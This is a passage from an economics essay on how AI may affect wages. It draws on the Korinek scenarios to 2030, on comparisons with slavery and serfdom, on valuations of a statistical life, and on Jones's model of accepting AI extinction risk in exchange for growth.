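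But a firm can cut entry-level jobs without laying anyone off if it stops hiring juniors. The economist Daron Acemoglu told CNBC that he saw growing evidence that AI was affecting entry-level jobs, but no convincing evidence yet that it was significantly affecting pay in any industry or group. He expects AI eventually to affect Americans more by lowering their pay than by reducing the number of jobs, because they change jobs readily and have a weak safety net.

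Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In Autor and Thompson's comparison, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent over 40 years while their pay rose by 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent while their pay fell by 13 per cent. A stable number of jobs therefore does not mean that technology has not affected pay.

Chatbots can handle whole conversations with customers, so call centres are a good place to look for direct replacement. In the United States, Edlich and Slok's figures show employment of customer service representatives falling by 5.3 per cent while their real pay rose by 2.6 per cent. These workers make up almost half of those in the 11 exposed occupations, and the changes in their jobs and pay are the reverse of what Slok claims for the whole group. Chatbots may be taking the easy calls and leaving the difficult ones to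 fewer, more experienced people, much as computers did with accounting clerks' work. Average pay would also rise if call centres had stopped hiring beginners.

### Bargaining power and crowding out

Employers can hold down wages without any new technology if they gain more power to set pay. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Bivens and Zipperer attribute slow wage growth to policy decisions that weakened workers. Their examples include the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They think technology has contributed little to slow wage growth, and that the best way to protect workers from AI is to strengthen their bargaining position.

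Data from 2026 fit this account. Fewer than 7 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union. Wage growth was the slowest since May 2021, even though unemployment was only 4.1 per cent. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management suggested that workers were finding it hard to move to better-paid jobs because firms were hiring so little. Morgan Stanley's economists attributed the second-quarter jump in profits to higher prices, since firms' costs per unit had barely changed. If a firm pays $60 in wages for goods that sell for $100 and then raises the price to $103, labour's share of its sales falls from 60 to 58 per cent.

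Weak bargaining power should hold down pay both in jobs exposed to AI and in unexposed ones, so it cannot easily explain why starting pay fell most in exposed jobs. But AI may also weaken workers' bargaining power. Azar and colleagues found that people in more exposed jobs move between employers significantly less often, which gives them fewer chances to use a rival offer to get a raise. An employer can also hold down pay by threatening to automate a job, even if the machine is not quite ready.

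When an economy has little spare capacity, spending on AI could also hurt workers by displacing spending that employs more people. Data centres compete with house builders for loans, electricians and power, and the extra demand for loans keeps interest rates high. If $1 million goes into servers instead of houses, there are fewer jobs for bricklayers, roofers and plumbers.

Figures in Roytburg's article are consistent with this. Net American imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. An imported server counts as American investment but creates hardly any manufacturing work in the United States. Hiring was weak, and high interest rates were hurting the housing market. But data centre construction was keeping many builders busy, and inflation was also helping to keep rates high.

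Crowding out lowers demand for workers whom AI cannot replace, and the effect would fade if the investment boom ended. If AI were replacing workers instead, finishing the data centres would make things worse for them, because they would be competing with more machines.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues' model of cognitive and other occupations shows how small today's effects could be even if large ones follow. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, since it sells the AI systems in question and supplied some of the usage data, but Korinek and colleagues state that the views are their own.

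| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
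| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The starting labour share of 60 per cent is a round figure for the whole economy, so it is not comparable with the 52.8 per cent for businesses. Because wages would grow by about 1.7 per cent a year without AI, cognitive workers still get raises in the substantial scenario. Even in the extreme scenario, their pay is only slightly lower in 2030 than in 2026.

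In the model's substantial scenario, AI can help with 30 per cent of the economy's tasks, and employers use it for 40 per cent of the work in those tasks, or 12 per cent of all work. Each use cuts costs enough to raise productivity by about 57 per cent. If capital were available without limit at the usual return, the average wage would end up 5.5 per cent higher than without AI. But AI makes firms want more capital, which pushes up its price. Each 1 per cent rise in the cost of renting capital lowers wages by about two-thirds of a per cent, so the average wage ends up only about 2 per cent higher.

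The scenarios also differ in what employers do with AI. In the modest one, AI takes over half of the work it touches and helps people with the rest, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. In the extreme one, AI takes over 90 per cent of that work and no new tasks appear. Office workers then look for jobs in other occupations, but few can quickly become electricians, which is why so many are unemployed in 2030.

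Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that employers used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work. By the same arithmetic, AI would have raised average pay by at most about half a per cent, which is too little to show up in national wage data. Edlich and Slok's figure of a 6.7 per cent gap by 2025 also looks high by comparison. In the substantial scenario, cognitive pay falls about 6 per cent behind other pay only in 2030, after AI use has grown more than eightfold. The 11 occupations use AI far more than the average office job, but a gap that large would still mean that pay had responded much sooner than it does in the model.

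The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out the fall in demand when people who lose their jobs spend less, which could push unemployment above the figures in the table. Because it assumes competitive markets, it cannot be used to test the bargaining-power explanation.

### Readings that would favour falling or stable wages

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Real hourly pay is a better guide to wages than the labour share, which could fall further without wages falling. Restrepo expects that share to shrink toward zero while pay holds up, and in the extreme scenario the average wage ends almost 10 per cent higher than without AI.

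Falling wages would become more likely if real pay stagnated for several years while output per hour grew quickly, and if the cuts in starting pay spread from junior to senior staff. In the model, pay outside offices rises as AI takes over cognitive work. If that pay fell instead, displaced office workers would probably be moving into other jobs faster than demand for those jobs grew, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

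Workers could fare worse if AI's productivity gains are disappointing than if they are large. Korinek and colleagues consider a version of the substantial scenario in which AI mostly replaces people, no new tasks appear and capital is slow to expand. Output is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of output. Firms in this case save little on each job they automate, so little new wealth is created to raise demand for other workers. Widespread automation with weak productivity growth would therefore be a bad sign for pay.

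Stable or rising wages would be more likely if new kinds of work kept appearing and if employers used AI mainly to assist people. Users now hand over the whole task in about half of conversations in Claude's chat service, and businesses do so in about three-quarters of the requests they send to the model through their own software. How long displaced workers search for a job would also help distinguish the scenarios. A search normally takes about three months, and the typical respondent in a survey of almost 11,000 American adults expected AI to lengthen it to about eight.

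The rival explanations imply different patterns. If employers' bargaining power is the main problem, pay should stay weak even in jobs that AI barely affects, and it should recover where unions or minimum wages become stronger. If AI investment is crowding out other spending, house building and hiring should pick up when that investment slows.

An occupation in which machines can do the whole job would test the long-run forecasts more directly. Hanson's model predicts that pay there will fall year after year along with the price of the machines. If customers still choose people at a higher price, or if the machines' work stays valuable as they multiply, pay should level off even as the machines get cheaper to build. Call centres may be among the first places to show which happens.

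## What slavery and serfdom show about cheap substitutes for free workers

Call centres can show what happens to pay in one occupation, but slavery and serfdom affected whole economies. Under slavery, one person owned another, and under serfdom, peasants owed a landlord unpaid work and could not leave without permission. In both systems, slaveholders and landlords got work for less than free workers would have accepted. Economists have studied what slaveholders paid for people, what slavery did to free workers' wages, and why coercion took hold in some places and not in others.

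### How slaveholders priced people

A slaveholder who bought a person in the American South was paying for future income, which Econlib describes as the value of what the person would produce minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management. Competition among buyers pushed the price up to the present value of that income, which is the amount someone would have to lend at the going interest rate to receive the same payments.

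Suppose an enslaved man of 20 grows cotton worth $130 a year, after the cost of land and tools, and his owner spends $30 a year on his upkeep and supervision. The owner expects to gain $100 a year for 30 years. At 7 per cent interest, the first $100 is worth about $93 at the time of purchase and the last only $13, and all 30 years of gains are worth $1,241. Actual prices were similar, and by the mid-1850s a prime-age field hand sold for upwards of $1,200, or about $40,000 in 2020 dollars. Prices peaked when people were in their mid-to-late twenties. A skilled blacksmith cost 55 per cent more than a field hand, and buyers paid up to 65 per cent less for someone who was disabled or whom they considered unreliable.

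Slave prices had risen steeply since 1845, and in 1905 the historian Ulrich Phillips, an apologist for slavery, argued that they had risen so far that owning people had become unprofitable. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this claim in a 1958 paper. According to Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, they estimated a planter's expected return from slave prices, cotton prices, yields, upkeep and life expectancy. The return on enslaved men was 4.5 to 6.5 per cent a year on typical land, up to 8 per cent on somewhat better land, and over 10 per cent on the best land along the Mississippi. Other American investments paid 6 to 8 per cent or less, so slavery was about as profitable as the alternatives. Later estimates mostly agree. Sutch's estimate of the average return is 6 to 8 per cent, and Econlib's is 8 to 10.

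Conrad and Meyer did a separate calculation for women, because a woman's owner also owned her children. They treated the children as a second product alongside cotton, and estimated a return of 7 to 8 per cent. In the example above, a woman whose field work brought in $60 a year would be worth about $745 for that work alone. But women in their late twenties sold for about 80 per cent of the price of men, which would be $993 here. Buyers would be paying the difference of about $250 for children she had not yet had.

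Raising a child for sale was a slow investment. If a child's upkeep cost $15 a year more than the child's work was worth, the net cost over 18 years would be about $510, including interest at 7 per cent. An owner who then sold the 18-year-old for $1,000 would gain $490, before allowing for the many children who died young.

Slaveholders in the older states, where much of the soil was worn out, made money by selling young people to cotton planters further south and west. Sutch calculates that slaveholders forced more than a tenth of the enslaved people in the exporting states to leave during the 1850s. Later research suggests that traders bought and resold 50 to 70 per cent of the people slaveholders moved across state lines. The median age at sale was 16, and many of the teenagers sold never saw their families again.

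### An open slave trade and a closed one

In the example, replacing an enslaved adult by raising a child costs $510, which corresponds to the cost of replacing an artificial worker. If a factory could make something for $510 and sell it for $1,000, it would make more until the price fell. Slaveholders could not expand supply this way because enslaved women in the exporting states already had an average of about seven surviving children, which Sutch considers close to the biological maximum.

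American planters also could not legally buy people from abroad after 1808, when Congress banned the import of enslaved people. Strong demand for cotton therefore raised the price of the people slaveholders already owned. Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, cite an average price of $377 in 1850 and $778 in 1860.

While the Atlantic slave trade was open, a Caribbean sugar planter who could buy a newly arrived captive for $300 had no reason to pay much more for a similar person on the next plantation, or to spend $510 raising a child. When demand for sugar grew, slave ships brought more people, which limited how much the price of captives rose. Cheap replacements also gave planters less financial reason to keep people alive. In most of the sugar colonies, deaths outnumbered births, and planters relied on the slave ships to maintain their workforce.

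American slaveholders after 1808 were in much the same position as owners of AI chips during a shortage, who gain when demand grows. Free workers have more to fear from a market like the Caribbean one, where employers can always buy another substitute at close to its cost.

### Poor whites in the Deep South

Many white workers in the cotton states competed with enslaved people. In LAWCHA's *Poor Whites and the Labor Crisis in the Slave South* (2017), the historian Keri Leigh Merritt describes the white people in the cotton belt, about a third of the total, who owned neither land nor slaves. Slaveholders brought more than 800,000 enslaved people into the Deep South, and by the 1840s slaveholders had little use for unskilled white workers except at planting and harvest. Employers hired these workers by the day, week or season, and many had to leave their families to look for work elsewhere.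 One man remembered earning $5 a month plus board in the late 1850s and being glad to find a job at all.

White workers who asked for better pay or safer conditions knew that employers could replace them with enslaved people. White workers also got some of the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and digging ditches, because an owner lost a valuable asset if an enslaved man died but lost nothing if a hired man did. In a second essay, *A Dual Emancipation* (Bunk), Merritt writes that slavery pushed white workers' wages in the South well below those in the North and reduced demand for white farmers, tenants and mechanics.

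We would expect low pay where employers have a cheap substitute, but slavery was not the only cause of these workers' poverty. The financial panic of 1837 had also caused many small farmers to lose their land, which forced more people to look for paid work. We cannot separate these causes by relying on personal memories of low pay or by comparing the Deep South with northern states that had different crops, cities and schools.

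### Higher wages across the river

Bleakley and Rhode tried to remove some of these differences by comparing counties on either side of the border between free and slave states in 1860. The border ran from New Jersey to Iowa and followed the Ohio River for much of the way. Farmers on the two banks had similar soil and weather and sold their crops at similar prices. Free workers' wages were about 10 per cent higher on the slave-state side, the opposite of what we would expect if slavery simply lowered their pay. The gap is clear for carpenters and farm hands. Day labourers' wages were also higher there, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance.

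Farmland within 300 miles of the border was also worth 46 per cent less on the slave side than on the free side, not counting buildings. A settler coming down the Ohio could therefore have had cheaper land and better pay on the southern bank, yet most settlers chose the northern one. Among male heads of household who had moved to the border counties from further away, 69 per cent of those born in the North and 59 per cent of those born in the South lived on the free side.

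Bleakley and Rhode conclude that free people disliked living in a slave society and would do so only if it paid more. If a farm hand will work on the northern bank for $1 a day but wants $1.10 to live on the southern one, Southern employers have to pay $1.10, even though they need workers no more than Northern employers do. The reasons for staying away probably included fear of revolts, militia duty, poor public schools and an unwillingness to work alongside enslaved people. In slides for a talk with the same title as their paper, Bleakley and Rhode (2025) show that the South's share of the country's free population fell from 42 per cent in 1790 to 30 per cent in 1860.

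For every thousand acres, the slave side of the border had almost six enslaved people and about forty fewer white people than the free side. So few enslaved people could not have displaced that many white people just by taking free workers' places.

*Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?* (Francis, 2025) disputes the part of this argument about land. Francis says that Bleakley and Rhode ignored much of the accepted practice for border comparisons, and that his own replication suggests they misreported some results. In his analysis, slavery lowered farm values only along certain stretches of the border. After abolition, southern farm values fell relative to the national average, and they fell most where slaveholders had owned the largest share of the population. That makes sense if landowners had profited from cheap labour and then lost it, although the war also did lasting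 damage. Francis argues that planters used enslaved people mainly where free Americans preferred not to settle. If so, many enslaved workers did jobs that few free workers wanted at the pay on offer.

High wages at the border are compatible with poverty among whites in the cotton belt. A labourer who earns 10 per cent more a day but works 200 days a year instead of 250 earns 12 per cent less over the year. The effect of slavery on free workers' pay may also have varied from place to place. Near the border, free workers could easily move to a free state, so employers had to match wages there. In the Deep South, moving was harder, and cotton planters could use enslaved workers for most tasks.

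The border comparison shows that free workers who could leave had some protection from competition with enslaved workers, not that this competition was harmless. Under full automation, workers could escape by moving only if some country or region kept artificial workers out.

### A model of emancipation

A border comparison cannot show what would have happened if slavery had ended everywhere at once. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, estimates this with a model of the whole economy in 1860. In the model, free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work, while slaveholders make those choices for enslaved people to maximize profit. The paper then calculates what changes when everyone makes these choices for themselves.

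Allen and colleagues use the records of American army forts to estimate how much of enslaved workers' output slaveholders took. The forts employed free workers and also hired enslaved people from their owners. For the same job at the same fort, the owner of an enslaved worker received 18 per cent less than a free worker did. Because the forts also paid for the enslaved workers' subsistence, Allen and colleagues treat the 18 per cent as the part of the workers' output spent on that subsistence, and the other 82 per cent as the owner's share.

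Emancipation raises enslaved people's welfare by almost 1,200 per cent in the model, which means slaveholders would have had to give them about 13 times as much to get them to accept the same work and living conditions voluntarily. Being able to decide how much to work is worth as much as a 361 per cent rise in pay, keeping what they earn a further 81 per cent, and choosing their own job and home another 55 per cent. These gains multiply to give the total (4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55 ≈ 13). Allen and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out the violence and humiliation of slavery.

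Free workers' welfare falls by 0.7 per cent because many freed people leave the plantations and compete with them in better jobs and places. Total output rises by 9.1 per cent. Manufacturing and services each grow by more than a fifth, while farm output falls by 29 per cent in the South and rises by 24 per cent in the North.

These results suggest that slavery slightly protected free workers as a group by confining enslaved people mostly to farm work in the South. But the model leaves out Bleakley and Rhode's main finding, that free people disliked living in a slave society. If they needed 10 per cent more pay to put up with it, the benefit of ending slavery would have far outweighed a 0.7 per cent loss for free workers in the South. The model also leaves out the burden on people who owned no slaves. For example, most able-bodied white men had to serve on patrols that policed enslaved people,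 or pay a fine or a substitute. Econlib cites an estimate that this duty cost at least $4.5 million a year.

The aftermath of the Civil War was worse than Allen and colleagues' model predicts. In 1880, output per person in the defeated southern states was still almost 20 per cent below its pre-war level. The freed population worked almost a third less than before, partly because women and children left the fields, so some of the fall in output reflects a gain in welfare. Allen and colleagues find that their model predicts most of the movement of workers well, but that freed people were less able to move than they had assumed. Racial violence and laws restricting Black workers are likely reasons.

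The model has a more basic limitation when applied to artificial workers. Emancipation changed where people worked, for whom and how hard, but not how many were available to work. Artificial workers would increase that number. The model's 0.7 per cent loss for free workers is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if employers could order millions of extra workers for every kind of job.

### When coercion pays

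The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) sets out a theory of when landowners gain by forcing people to work. It starts with a puzzle from Russian history, where peasants who were free before 1550 had become serfs a century later. During that time the government needed a large army but could not afford to pay the soldiers, so it gave them estates to live on. But peasants were leaving central Russia for newly conquered land along the Volga, and the new landowners could not find enough workers. The government responded by gradually taking away the peasants' right to move.

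Domar argued that land brings its owner no income if anyone can have some. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 50 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer it 100 sacks, which is all it would produce for him. If the law ties the family to his estate, he can leave it 50 sacks and keep the other 50. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

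Landowners have no reason to force people to work when labour is plentiful. Suppose the population grows until all the good land is in use and one more family adds only 52 sacks. Families looking for work will then accept 52, so a landowner who forced them to work for 50 would gain only two sacks per family, and guarding them would cost more than that. He can let them go, hire them back and live on the rent from his land, so they become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor."

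Artificial workers could reduce the gain from forced labor, as population growth does in this example. If a person's work is worth $30 an hour and food and shelter cost $5, someone who could force that person to work would gain up to $25 an hour. If competition from machines cuts the value of the work to $6, the gain falls to $1. A government or company that wanted more output would then do better to buy machines than to enslave people.

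This reasoning depends on wages falling. If people's work kept its value, as Restrepo expects, there would still be a gain from forcing them to do it. Cheap machines could also make guarding people cheaper, so even a gain of $1 an hour might make forced labour worthwhile. Domar's theory also implies that when labour becomes plentiful, income goes to whoever owns the scarce input, which in Russia would have been land. In an automated economy it could be land, energy or chips, and people who wanted power or wealth would have more reason to seize those than to seize workers.

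Most historians rejected Domar's theory because of the Black Death, the plague that killed a large part of Europe's population after 1347. The plague left survivors with far more land each, so under the theory serfdom should have become harsher. Serfdom declined in western Europe, though it later intensified in much of eastern Europe. Domar admitted he could not explain the western case without politics. He suggested that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted the remaining peasants to be free to move.

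In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) point out that a shortage of labour has two opposite effects. It makes forced labour more valuable to landlords, but it also gives serfs better places to run to. Which effect is stronger can depend on a country's laws, so comparing countries is a poor test. Klein and colleagues compared villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using records from 1757. The villages had similar institutions, and landlords controlled who could move between them. Villages with more land per worker owed their landlords more forced labour, as Domar predicted. The effect was modest for people's own working time and much larger when the measure included the work of their animals.

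The Bohemian evidence supports a limited version of the theory, that landlords use more coercion when workers are scarce if the law already allows it. Scarcity did not create that law, which might survive even if workers became plentiful. Domar noted that landowners imposed serfdom on Ukraine in the eighteenth century. He thought landowners could do this even without free land, as long as an extra worker produced much more than subsistence. Abundant artificial workers would therefore weaken one motive for coercing people, but they would not guarantee anyone's freedom.

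### How long slave economies lasted

Some historians used to believe that American slavery was about to collapse on its own. Charles Ramsdell argued in 1929 that without the Civil War it would have died out within "perhaps a generation, probably less." Conrad and Meyer found that slavery was profitable, which counts against this view. Sutch points out that it could have survived even without high profits, because the price of enslaved people would have adjusted.

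In the earlier example, suppose the price of cotton halves. The man now produces cotton worth $65 a year instead of $130, and his owner gains $35 instead of $100. The man's price falls from $1,241 to $434, and anyone who buys him at that price still earns 7 per cent. The previous owner has lost almost two-thirds of his investment, but has no financial reason to free the man. Raising a child for $510 is no longer profitable when the price is $434, but keeping an adult is profitable until the value of his work falls below the $30 a year it costs to keep him.

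Progress would not necessarily have ended slavery either. Free workers are often more productive because they have more to gain from working well, but they cost more. Domar showed that an owner seeking the most profit will free people only if the extra output is worth more than the extra pay. New technology can raise both. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, greatly increased the profits from American slavery.

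Slavery could have been ended from within by one economic force, slaves buying their own freedom. Moes, in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, objected to Conrad and Meyer's view that economic forces often help to keep slavery going. Econlib describes how they can instead undermine it. If a slave is worth $1,200 to a planter but could earn enough as a free carpenter to pay $1,500 for himself over several years, both gain if he buys his freedom. Such purchases were common in the ancient world and in Latin America.

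Southern legislatures prevented many of these purchases. By the Civil War, seven slave states required special legislative approval before an owner could free anyone, partly because large free Black communities would have made it easier for enslaved people to escape or resist. In Delaware, where owners had freed many people, 90 per cent of Black residents were free by 1860. American slavery therefore lasted partly because governments made it hard for enslaved people to become free and made other people pay for patrols. Owners had a great deal to protect, since the people they held were valued at between $2.7 billion and $3.7 billion in 1860, one of the largest stores of wealth in the country.

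Slave economies also did not collapse for lack of customers, though most of their workers had hardly any money to spend. Sutch cites estimates that income per person grew 1.45 per cent a year in the South and 1.30 per cent in the North between 1840 and 1860, although the South remained much poorer. This is some evidence against Ford's view that workers must earn enough to buy what the economy produces. But southern planters sold most of their cotton to mills in Britain and the northern states, where free workers earned wages and bought clothes. If machines did all the work everywhere, there would be no wage earners to sell to.

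Politics was a greater threat to slavery than falling profits. In 1858, white mechanics in Jackson, Mississippi, demanded that owners stop hiring out enslaved craftsmen who took their work, and one speaker warned that the future of slavery depended on it. Merritt argues that slaveholders' fear of losing poor whites' support, along with pressure from abolitionists and enslaved people, helped push the South toward secession. In Bohemia, forced labour existed by 1350 and lasted until 1848, despite a general uprising in 1680. These systems could last for centuries with government support, and they ended when wars, revolts or reforms removed it.

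### Where the comparison fails

Unlike machines, enslaved people resisted by working slowly, running away and sometimes rebelling, so owners used force mainly for work that was easy to watch. Nearly three-quarters of enslaved Americans worked on plantations. For skilled jobs, owners often found it cheaper to offer rewards, and some let craftsmen find their own employers in return for a share of their pay. Bohemian landlords also used forced labour for simple tasks and paid workers for tasks that needed care. These practices gave free workers in skilled trades some protection from being undercut. AI systems also need supervision, but they already do some skilled office work, so skill may protect people less.

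Owners also had to feed, clothe and house the people they held. A slaveholder could not keep hiring someone out for less than this cost without losing money, so enslaved workers could not undercut free workers' wages as far as machines might.

Artificial workers differ most from enslaved workers in how fast their numbers could grow. The enslaved population of the United States rose from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860, nearly all of it through births. It grew by 2.4 per cent a year, doubling every 29 years. The computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has been doubling about every ten months. The Atlantic slave trade could increase a colony's workforce faster than births could, but only by moving people from elsewhere, whereas factories could add artificial workers everywhere at once. If free workers' wages did not collapse under slavery, the reason may be that slaveholders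 never had enough enslaved people to fill most jobs outside the plantations.

Above all, slaveholders wronged the people they forced to work. A machine without feelings or interests cannot be wronged in this way, so replacing forced labour with such machines would be an enormous moral gain. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have experiences that matter morally. If one could, making it work without its consent might resemble slavery morally as well as economically. But a baker who competes with a $16-an-hour machine earns no more than $16 an hour whether or not the machine can suffer. That would change only if people acted on the machine's behalf, for example by legally requiring wages or time off for artificial workers, which would raise the cost of using them.

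## What a human life is worth when work earns little

Slaveholders priced a person by the income they expected from that person's future work. Courts make a similar calculation when they decide how much to compensate a family for a death. If machines drove down wages, this calculation would put a lower value on human lives. American regulators now use a different measure, which depends on how much people can spend rather than what they earn. The two measures can move in opposite directions, and neither determines how a government would treat people whose work it no longer needed.

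### Counting lost pay

The forgone-earnings method values a life at the pay the person would have received by living longer. Someone who would have earned $50,000 a year for another 30 years loses $1.5 million. At 3 per cent interest, those earnings are worth about $980,000 today. If competition from artificial workers cuts the wage by 90 per cent, to $5,000, the value falls to about $98,000.

American courts use this method in wrongful-death suits, where a family sues whoever caused a death. An economist usually testifies about what the dead person would have earned, and in many states the court subtracts what the person would have spent on themselves. Workers' compensation schemes commonly pay a widow or widower about two-thirds of the dead worker's wage. The fund that Congress set up for victims of the September 11 attacks also started from lost earnings, then added $250,000 for each death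 and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant. Awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to about $7 million, largely because some victims had earned far more than others.

Lost pay is a reasonable measure of what a family needs to live as it did before a death, but a poor measure of what the life was worth, since it values a retired teacher's life at zero.

Lower damages can also make companies less careful. Suppose a haulage firm could prevent one death by spending $200,000 on better brakes. If a death costs the firm $980,000 in damages, it buys the brakes. If wages have collapsed and a death costs $98,000, paying the damages is cheaper. Courts can reduce this effect by awarding money for grief or by punishing recklessness. A regulator can also require the brakes, but it then has to decide how much safety is worth.

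### What people will pay for safety

Suppose a new crash barrier would lower the risk of death for each of 100,000 drivers by 1 in 100,000, preventing one death on average. If each driver would pay $142 for it, they would pay $14.2 million in total, which economists call the value of a statistical life. This figure describes what many people together will pay to avoid a small risk to each of them, and hardly anyone would accept the same sum in exchange for certain death.

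The figure in the example comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department updated in March 2026. It is the official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen since then because prices and real incomes have risen.

The economic theory behind such figures values a year of life as:

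value of a year of life = u(c) / u′(c)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year. The numerator, u(c), is utility, or how good a year at that level of consumption is for the person, with death counted as zero. The denominator, u′(c), is marginal utility, or how much better one more dollar of consumption would make the year. The ratio is the value of the year in dollars. Richer people have a somewhat better year and gain less from an extra dollar, so they will give up more dollars to stay alive.

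In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the growth economist Charles Jones (2023) uses typical American numbers. If a statistical life is worth $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, each year is worth $250,000. That is roughly six times average consumption, which is about $40,000 a year.

The formula doesn't include wages, so someone who spends $50,000 a year from dividends values safety as much as an otherwise similar person who earns and spends $50,000. If wages collapse, the effect on the value of life therefore depends on whether people have other income.

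Economists measure the link with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1 per cent. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) puts it at about 0.55 in more affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones, based on studies of what people say they would pay for lower risks. The table applies these estimates to someone who now lives on a wage of $50,000 and for whom the official figure is about right.

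| | Today | Wage collapses, large dividends | Wage collapses, no other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total income | $50,000 | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Forgone earnings over 30 years | $980,000 | $98,000 | $98,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $26 million | $1.4 million to $4 million |

For the person with dividends, one measure of the value of their life nearly doubles and the other falls by nine-tenths. Government benefits would have the same effect as dividends if they were as large and people could count on them. The last column gives a range because the elasticity seems to rise as income falls. With an elasticity of 0.55 the figure would be $4 million, and with 1.0 it would be $1.4 million.

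*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the average value of a statistical life at $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. The lower figure reflects a lack of money, not a weaker wish to live. A farmer who lives on a few dollars a day cannot pay much for a safer road, however dangerous the current one is.

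### The official figure is a choice

American agencies avoid the worst of this problem by using an average value for everyone, so saving a life counts for as much in a poor neighbourhood as in a rich one. That average can still be wrong if wages and total incomes stop moving together. The Department of Transportation adjusts its figure in proportion to real income, which it measures by the median weekly earnings of full-time workers. If those earnings fell by 90 per cent while dividends tripled most people's incomes, the figure would drop to about $1.4 million even though people had become willing to pay more for safety. The department could prevent this by tracking total income or consumption instead.

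Agencies have also departed from the usual figure for reasons unrelated to pay. Under 2024 guidance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued the life of a child, who earns nothing, at twice that of an adult. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) and went back to one value for all ages.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the agency considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026).

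Suppose a filter for power stations costs $100 million and prevents ten deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit is $142 million, which exceeds the cost. Without a dollar value, the analysis lists only a cost of $100 million and ten deaths prevented, and officials can weigh the deaths as they like. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Newsday that using a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented." The agency did this even though wages had not collapsed, so the protection such figures give people depends on whether officials use them, as well as on how much people earn or own.

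### Why richer people should take fewer risks

Jones used the formula to work out how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to start using the AI. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent a year, the risk would be as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, and it would make sense never to start.

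As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. When it is worth ten times their consumption, the expected harm from another year of AI equals the benefit, and people should stop using it. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, people should continue for 40 years. Their consumption then grows 55-fold if they survive, but they run a 1-in-3 risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption declines somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2 in Jones's notation, against 1 for logarithmic utility), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

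The same reasoning applies to people who are rich and poor at the same time. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives these values:

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, relative to own consumption | Highest yearly risk worth taking for 10% more consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 2.5 times | 4% |
| US average | 6 times | 1.7% |
| Twice the US average | 13 times | 0.8% |

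Someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about a fifth of the risk that someone who consumes half the average would accept. The richer person already has most of the benefits money can bring and would lose more by dying.

Even unlimited wealth raises the risk of extinction that people should accept only a little. In a second model with the same risk aversion, Jones considers a single gamble at the start. People should accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent in return for growth of 10 per cent a year, and up to 7 per cent for infinite consumption straight away. The limit rises to 29 per cent if AI brings fast growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

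Jones had already applied the idea to technology in general in *Life and Growth* (2011). In his model, as a society gets richer, it should move researchers from work that raises consumption to work that saves lives. In one version, concern for safety might slow growth from 4 per cent a year to 1 per cent.

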